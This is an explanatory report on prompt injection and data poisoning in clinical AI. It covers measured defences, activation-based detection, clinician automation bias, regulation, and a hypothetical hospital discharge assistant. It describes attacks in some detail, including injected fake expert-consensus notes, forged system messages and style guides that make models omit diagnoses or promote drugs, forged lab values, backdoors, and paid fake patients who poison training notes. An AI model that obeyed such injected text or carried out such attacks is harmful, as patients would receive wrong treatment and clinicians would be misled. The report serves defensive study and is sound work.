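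Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained to ignore instructions in data, reduced overall attack success only from 52.2% to 48.9% for the single model and from 60.9% to 54.7% for MDAgents. Accuracy without an attack fell from 83.2% to 76.5% for the single model and from 81.4% to 61.9% for MDAgents. On the single model, five of the six persuading attacks succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign than against ordinary Llama. Attack success rates cover only the questions that each model answered correctly without an attack, so the rates for Meta-SecAlign and ordinary Llama are based on somewhat different questions. Still, there is no sign that training a model to ignore instructions helps it resist arguments.

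### Checking each judgement against the findings

For the records in which a system had followed an injection, the researchers asked the same model directly whether the patient's findings supported the injected passage. Surprisingly, Qwen and Llama rejected it in 84–89% of these records. The models could identify most of the false passages when asked, but didn't use that ability when deciding the case.

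The team built its defence on this result. Doctors commonly separate what a patient reported and what examinations and tests showed from their own assessment and plan. The defence makes the same division after the system has given a first answer:

1. A small model, the labeler, reads the record one sentence at a time and labels each sentence as an observation or an interpretation. Symptoms and test results are observations. Diagnoses, recommendations, instructions and general medical claims are interpretations, as is anything unclear.
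2. A second model, the screener, checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise a checker judges every interpretation using only the observations and its own medical knowledge. Its prompt tells it to ignore who is supposed to have made a claim, and it doesn't see the system's answer.
4. The software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system answers again from what remains.

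One of the team's cases concerns a newborn exposed to HIV, who should receive the drug zidovudine to prevent infection. An injected note claimed that an expert consensus favoured reassurance and follow-up, and MDAgents recommended those instead. The labeler classed the note as an interpretation, along with a genuine sentence stating that a detectable viral load puts the newborn at high risk. The screener found that the note supported MDAgents' answer, so the case went to the checker, which accepted the genuine sentence but rejected the note. After the software deleted the note, MDAgents recommended zidovudine.

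Without the separation in the first step, the checker reads the false note as part of the evidence, so the note can serve as evidence for its own claim. In a test on 100 questions, the expert-consensus attack succeeded in 10% of cases with the full defence and in 33–40% without the labeler.

### How well the check works

Across the five combinations of system and model, the defence reduced attack success on MedQA to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. On the MedMisBench questions, attack success against MDAgents with Qwen fell from 25–36% to 4–5%. With MedGemma-27B, a medical model, the defence reduced attack success from 53.7% to 6.0% for MDAgents and from 44.9% to 4.9% for MedAgents.

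The results on MPIB's poisoned documents were weaker. The share of harmful answers fell from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. MedQA may be an easier test because the attacker's option was a wrong answer picked at random, which the findings will often contradict. A real attacker could choose the most plausible wrong treatment. If the injected text favored one ordinary blood-pressure drug over another, the findings might support both.

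Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could adapt. Three attacks aimed at particular steps, for example by presenting a recommendation as a finding, succeeded in 3–14% of cases. But when another model could rewrite the injection up to five times after seeing the system's answer, at least one attempt succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence. The rewriting model had no information about how the defence worked. Nobody has yet tested the defence against attacks optimised with access to its models, which is how other researchers broke several of the training methods.

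The defence uses about 8,000 tokens per record, which costs roughly $2 per 1,000 records. It intervened in about 1% of records without injected text and changed 0.2% of correct answers. It would probably cost more and intervene more often in a hospital, because real notes are long and contain many conclusions for the checker to judge, whereas exam questions are short and mostly give findings, leaving the conclusion to the candidate.

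### When the specialist knows more than the model

Most failures occur at the checker. On average across the experiments, the labeler correctly classified 97% of the injected passages that had misled a system, the screener forwarded 96% of those records, and the checker rejected the injected text in 87%.

The checker can also reject good advice. To measure this, the researchers added true notes, written in the same style as the false ones but supporting the right answer. A true note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen on MedQA from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence on. On the hardest MedMisBench questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the defence on. In both cases, the defence removed more than 60% of the benefit.

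This happens because the checker passes only judgements it can confirm. A referral letter is most useful when the specialist knows something the model doesn't, such as a recent guideline, but that is also when the checker has the least basis for approving the advice. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker trusted medical sources. That should help with published knowledge, but not when a specialist departs from it for reasons the letter doesn't state.

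Showing the clinician a rejected judgement, marked as unconfirmed, would be safer than deleting it without notice. The team didn't test this, and it would depend on the clinician judging the note better than the model did.

The detectors complement the judgement check to some extent. Against MDAgents with Llama, 2% of instructing attacks succeeded when PromptArmor was used, compared with 15% for the judgement check. A system could run PromptArmor first and then the check, since PromptArmor removes text without blocking the answer.

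### When the attacker falsifies a finding

The defence relies on the observations being true. Suppose a patient's potassium is dangerously high, but a forged letter reports a low value and recommends a potassium supplement. The labeler would correctly class the value as an observation. The checker would then find that the supplement suits the low value and pass the recommendation. If a doctor's genuine note warned against potassium, the checker might delete the warning because the forged value contradicts it, and the defence would then have made the attack more effective.

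Sakib and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of their defence. They are probably harder to write than a note citing an expert consensus, because a false value has to be consistent with the rest of the record, while the note requires no knowledge of the patient. But someone who forges a referral letter may know the patient's history, and models seem prone to accepting false details. Hauke and colleagues cite a study in which models elaborated on fabricated clinical details in 50–82% of cases.

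The knowledge-graph check that Alber's team built wouldn't catch a false potassium value, because a database of general medical facts doesn't contain any patient's results. Sakib's team concludes that someone has to check the value at its source. For a test done in the hospital, ordinary software could compare the number in the letter with the record in the laboratory's system. Checking a result from an outside laboratory would require a secure link to that laboratory or a repeat test. There is no such database for symptoms and examination findings, so a clinician would have to ask or examine the patient again.

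### Reading the model's internal state

Another approach looks for signs of manipulation inside the model, without changing the record. Hauke's team, which had used hidden instructions to make Gemma-3-27B omit diagnoses or recommend nifedipine, took this approach. They used a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that translates internal activity into English and back.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short description z. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

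L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The fraction of variance explained measures reconstruction quality. It equals 1 − L/E, where E is the error from always guessing the average activation. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and the autoencoders trained on three Claude models scored 0.6–0.8.

Hauke's team used a verbalizer that Anthropic's researchers had trained for Gemma. After Gemma answered, the software collected the activation for each token of the answer at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the verbalizer described each one. A judging model, gpt-oss-120b, read the descriptions and decided whether an injection had influenced the answer. The judge never received the patient's record, so instructions hidden there couldn't affect it directly. For comparison, it also read the answers alone, without the descriptions. The table shows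 the percentage of attacked cases the judge flagged, for 50 discharge summaries and 19 medical images.

| Attack | Text, from internal state | Text, from answer | Images, from internal state | Images, from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses, fake style guide | 98 | 4 | 95 | 21 |
| Omit diagnoses, forged system message | 90 | 2 | 79 | 32 |
| Promote drugs, fake style guide | 78 | 24 | 95 | 53 |
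| Promote drugs, forged system message | 14 | 0 | 79 | 21 |

The method detected omissions well. The descriptions of Gemma's activity mentioned an effort to keep everything positive, and the method also detected 98–100% of the omissions with Llama-3.3-70B.

The 14% is more worrying because it is for the attack that worked for every patient. Recommending a common drug may involve much the same activity inside the model whether the reason is medical or planted.

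That would be a serious problem for injections that persuade, which Hauke's team didn't test. A model that follows a hidden order to reassure the patient may represent the order separately from the medical facts, but a model that has accepted a false guideline may have no separate order to detect, since it is answering the question as well as it can from what it read. The judge's prompt also listed the kinds of attack in the experiment, such as omission and promotion, so the judge might be more likely to miss a kind that wasn't listed.

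With Gemma, false alarms occurred in at most 2 of 50 clean text cases and 1 of 19 clean image cases. But attacks would presumably be rare. If one record in a thousand contained an omission attack, even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every real attack.

### Are the descriptions true?

A description can be inaccurate and still help to reconstruct an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The training objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Descriptions stay readable because the developers first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

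Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. General themes were more reliable, especially when they recurred over several tokens. This suits Hauke's method fairly well, because the judge looks for a theme, such as suppressing bad news, across the whole answer. Using the descriptions to find out which diagnosis was missing would be much riskier.

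The source of the verbalizer's information is also uncertain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of putting activations into words. On simple factual questions, Llama averaged 64% from the original text alone, the same as the better of the two methods with access to the activations. When the verbalizer contained facts that the target model lacked, its answers often drew on those facts. Hauke's verbalizer might likewise be reporting that the input contained a suspicious style guide, whether or not the guide changed the answer.

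This matters less for an alarm than for an explanation. The descriptions clearly differed between attacked and clean records, and a hospital would want to know about a hidden style guide even if it had no effect on the model. But if the signal comes mostly from the input, a detector that needs less compute might find it too. Hauke's team cites PIShield, a simple classifier that reads activations directly and reportedly misses 1.4% of injections with 0.5% false alarms. Those figures are for injected instructions, so PIShield may have the same difficulty with text that only argues for a wrong decision.

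### Can the clinician catch it?

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to review a model's output before acting on it. The two physicians in Hauke's study flagged almost none of the omissions, even though their instructions, which were the same as the judging model's, told them to look for omission. They did much better on the drug recommendations planted through images, flagging 87% with the style guide and 74% with the forged system message. A reviewer can see an odd recommendation in the answer itself but has to check the record to notice a missing diagnosis.

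Access to the facts doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to accept a computer's advice over contrary evidence. Researchers call this automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though all of them could see the image. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers reason to trust the system, as months of good performance would in a hospital.

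Training in using AI doesn't prevent this either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The errors reduced the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points over all six cases. If the other three cases were unaffected, the drop on the flawed ones was about 37 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

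The effect isn't always so large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion in 38 of them, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the percentage understates how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

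Invented citations may be particularly persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. But an attacker who plants a false guideline also makes a source appear to support a wrong answer. The physicians had answered before seeing the model's answer, so asking clinicians to decide first isn't enough protection.

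The same study also shows why hospitals want these systems. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and the model's advice led to 110 wrong answers being corrected and 23 right answers being changed to wrong ones. These results justify some trust in the model, which an attacker can exploit.

Review is probably weakest in routine work. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed draft replies to patients. They sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and all but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. The discharge assistant's messages would get the same kind of quick check.

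Better warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians received some flawed advice from ChatGPT. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which averaged assessments by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians. Explanations have been less successful. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

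The traffic lights addressed errors in ChatGPT's advice, not in the patient's record. If the three rating models all read a record containing the same injected note, they could agree on the wrong answer, as the agents in MDAgents did. A rating based only on the findings, like Sakib's check, would avoid some of these errors. When a recommendation rests on a single outside letter, the most useful warning might be to tell the clinician that and show them the letter, so they could phone the practice that supposedly sent it.

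## What do regulators and security agencies ask of clinical AI systems?

Whether the law requires such defences in the discharge assistant depends largely on whether it treats the assistant as a medical device. The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning explicitly and will bind the makers of most AI-based medical devices from August 2028. A US statute already requires makers of connected medical devices to keep them secure, but it mentions neither data poisoning nor prompt injection. Security agencies give much more specific advice about prompt injection, but following it is voluntary.

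### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. The Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which would cover a backdoored model that a vendor downloads and fine-tunes.

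Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection. A letter with a hidden instruction is clearly an input designed to make the model err, so a regulator would probably consider it covered. A letter with a false dose is harder to classify, because the model may report the letter correctly, and it's debatable whether the attacker has exploited any vulnerability in the system.

Article 15 also sets no pass mark. Measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks, and the Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks. Unless future standards call for testing with adaptive attacks, a vendor could run a fixed test and report a reassuringly low attack success rate. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, but not its attack success rate.

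### When the duties begin

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Legislators postponed the date from 2 August 2027 because the technical standards and assessment bodies weren't ready, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

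Products already on the market by the 2028 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type of system, including copies sold later, so a vendor that sells its first discharge assistant in July 2028 could keep selling the same design to private hospitals without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

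Replacing the assistant's language model would probably count as a significant change. This gives vendors a reason to keep an old model, even though newer models, at least Anthropic's, have tended to resist prompt injection better.

The rules could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 proposal that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices.

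### Tools outside the device rules

An AI-based device counts as high-risk in the EU if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI-based devices, including decision-support software, but not some low-risk devices that their makers can certify. The July amendment also excludes features that only assist users or save time, unless their failure would endanger health. A general chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser is normally outside the device rules because its maker doesn't intend it for a medical purpose.

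In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, such as scheduling and billing tools, and many electronic record systems from the legal definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses scans or advises patients doesn't qualify for this exclusion.

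Some functions of the discharge assistant could therefore be regulated as a device while others are not. Booking a follow-up appointment is administrative. Drafting an order might qualify for the exclusion if the assistant shows the clinician its reasons, but advising the patient about treatment would not. The exclusion assumes that clinicians who can check a recommendation will do so, but the trials of automation bias give reason to doubt this.

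### What the FDA requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. Section 524B of the US drug and device law applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Submission Deficiencies* lists two of the section's legal requirements for device makers. Makers must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and they must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

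The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), final guidance issued in February, recommends how to design a secure device and what to document when applying for approval. These recommendations are not binding (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, 2026).

The FDA named data poisoning in a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, according to the National Law Review. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, lists the draft's seven examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect: poisoning, theft or reconstruction of the model, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and drift. Prompt injection is not among them, although the list isn't meant to be complete. On another page, Blue Goat Cyber includes prompt injection among the threats that applications are "now expected" to address, but also notes that the FDA issued the draft for comment,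 not for use.

A maker can't safely ignore injection on these grounds, since a device that follows instructions in a stranger's letter is hardly secure. But the maker has to decide what reasonable assurance against injection means, and the FDA has to judge whether that standard is good enough.

### Containing injection instead of eliminating it

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advises developers to reduce its likelihood and impact. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may not be a good use for a language model. He warns against products that claim to "stop" injection, and against filters that block known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their attacks.

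His post puts most weight on fixed safeguards outside the model. It also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. While the discharge assistant reads a referral letter, it would have only the outside practice's privileges, so it couldn't draft orders in the hospital's system or message the hospital's patients. The rule protects against both hidden orders and false doses, but it stops the assistant from doing much of its job.

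In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST advises designers to assume that prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material, because existing defences don't stop every technique. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to applications built on language models, and says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. It recommends limiting what the model can access, marking outside content, having a person approve high-risk actions, and testing with simulated attacks.

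In May 2026, six security agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint advice on AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of their language models, and gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually, limiting them to low-risk tasks and monitoring them continuously. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that the tasks should be non-sensitive.

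Taken literally, this advice rules out the discharge assistant, which reads confidential records and drafts medication orders. Imprivata's survey suggests many hospitals are already more ambitious than the advice allows. The agencies were writing for government and industry in general, so they didn't weigh the risk against benefits to patients.

### A workflow for hospitals

Goh and colleagues turn much of this advice into a workflow for healthcare. Before deployment, the developer documents where the training data and the base model came from, and the hospital's IT security team verifies this and arranges tests for backdoors. A clinical governance committee then oversees tests of the model's reasoning on realistic cases, including some that resemble the hospital's own patients. If a model fails, staff should escalate the failure instead of simply rejecting the model, since a failure late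 in the process may indicate a sophisticated attack.

After deployment, the workflow has four layers:

1. The software verifies the user's identity and limits how often each user can send requests.
2. A filter screens prompts, notes and imported documents for known attack patterns.
3. Another program checks that each tool call is within the assistant's permitted scope.
4. A clinician approves any high-impact action, such as changing a record or making a referral.

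The second layer's filter has the weakness David C describes. Checking tool calls, as Progent does, is much more promising. Goh and colleagues also recommend separating conversation memory by user, especially in chatbots for patients. Separating memory would have blocked the attack on the health-records agent, whose users shared one memory.

Tests of clinical reasoning could reveal a model that gives everyone bad advice about a common drug, but they would usually miss a backdoor. Goh and colleagues' hope that such tests will expose a poisoned model is therefore only partly justified. They present the whole workflow as a concept that still needs testing in real hospitals.

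### Eight hypothetical poisoning attacks

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026) covers only attacks on training. The team used 41 earlier studies to construct eight scenarios. None describes a real incident, and the team ran no attacks. The detection times in the table are expert estimates.

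| System attacked | How the poison gets in | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector for X-rays | Insider adds images to the archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Clinical language model | Insider adds biased feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider adds fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model that several hospitals train together | One hospital sends poisoned updates | Over a year | Medium |
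| AI scribe and the models trained on its notes | Fake patients recite scripted histories | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider alters past records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | Insider alters past crisis records | Over a year | Low |
| Commercial medical model | Attacker poisons it at the vendor | Over a year | Medium |

"Medium" means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and "low" means that the team extrapolated with considerable uncertainty. No scenario received a "high" rating, which requires direct support from studies relevant to healthcare.

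In the most unusual scenario, an attacker pays 200–500 people $100–400 each to visit clinics over 12–18 months and describe invented symptoms, which AI scribes write into the record. The hospital later trains its models on these notes. Goh's provenance checks wouldn't help, because the notes come from the hospital's own clinics. Finding the pattern would require comparing many patients' visits. US and EU privacy laws make this difficult, though Abtahi and colleagues concede that the laws don't forbid it.

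The paper claims more broadly that 100–500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a healthcare model of any size. Like Souly's 250-document result, this may well be true of backdoors but is less certain for false medical claims without a trigger.

MEDLEY, the main defence that Abtahi and colleagues propose, runs several different models on the same cases and alerts staff when the models' pattern of disagreement changes. If one vendor's model started to recommend a particular drug to certain patients and the others didn't, staff would investigate. This might catch a poisoned model if the other models hadn't learned from the same data. It wouldn't help much against a letter containing injected instructions, because every model would read the letter. Nobody has yet measured MEDLEY's false alarms or cost in a hospital.

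Abtahi and colleagues also criticise the AI Act for lacking specific requirements for adversarial testing. Article 15 partly fills this gap by requiring resilience to data poisoning, but it doesn't prescribe any test for it.

### The requirements applied to the discharge assistant

The next table applies the main checks to three attacks on the discharge assistant: a backdoor in its model, a letter containing instructions to send the record to a stranger, and a letter containing a false dose. Nobody has tested these requirements together, so the verdicts are judgements based on the experiments described earlier.

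| Check | Backdoored model | Letter with a hidden order | Letter with a false dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where the model came from | Catches a tampered copy, not a flawed original | No | No |
| Tests for backdoors | Sometimes | No | No |
| Tests on realistic cases | Only if a case contains the trigger | No | No |
| Software bill of materials | Helps trace affected products later | No | No |
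| User identity checks and rate limits | No | No | No |
| Filter for known attack patterns | No | Catches crude wording | No |
| Limits on tool calls | Block forbidden actions | Yes, if outside addresses are forbidden | No |
| Only the letter writer's privileges | No | Yes | Stops the order, not a wrong summary |
| Clinician's approval | If the error is noticeable | Probably, if the address is visible | Only if the clinician checks the dose |

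Identity checks fail in all three cases because a genuine clinician makes an ordinary request. A bill of materials would help trace a backdoored model only if the maker lists the model as a component, along with the software that runs it.

Few safeguards other than the privilege rule and an attentive clinician would stop the false dose. In Goh's example, a discharge assistant prepares medication changes and a clinician approves them. This is sensible, but it relies on the clinician to notice a plausible wrong number, even at the end of a busy shift.

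Logs can show what happened in these attacks, though they can't prevent them. David C suggests keeping enough information to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He adds that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give early warning. A log of the full input would contain confidential records, so it would need protection too.
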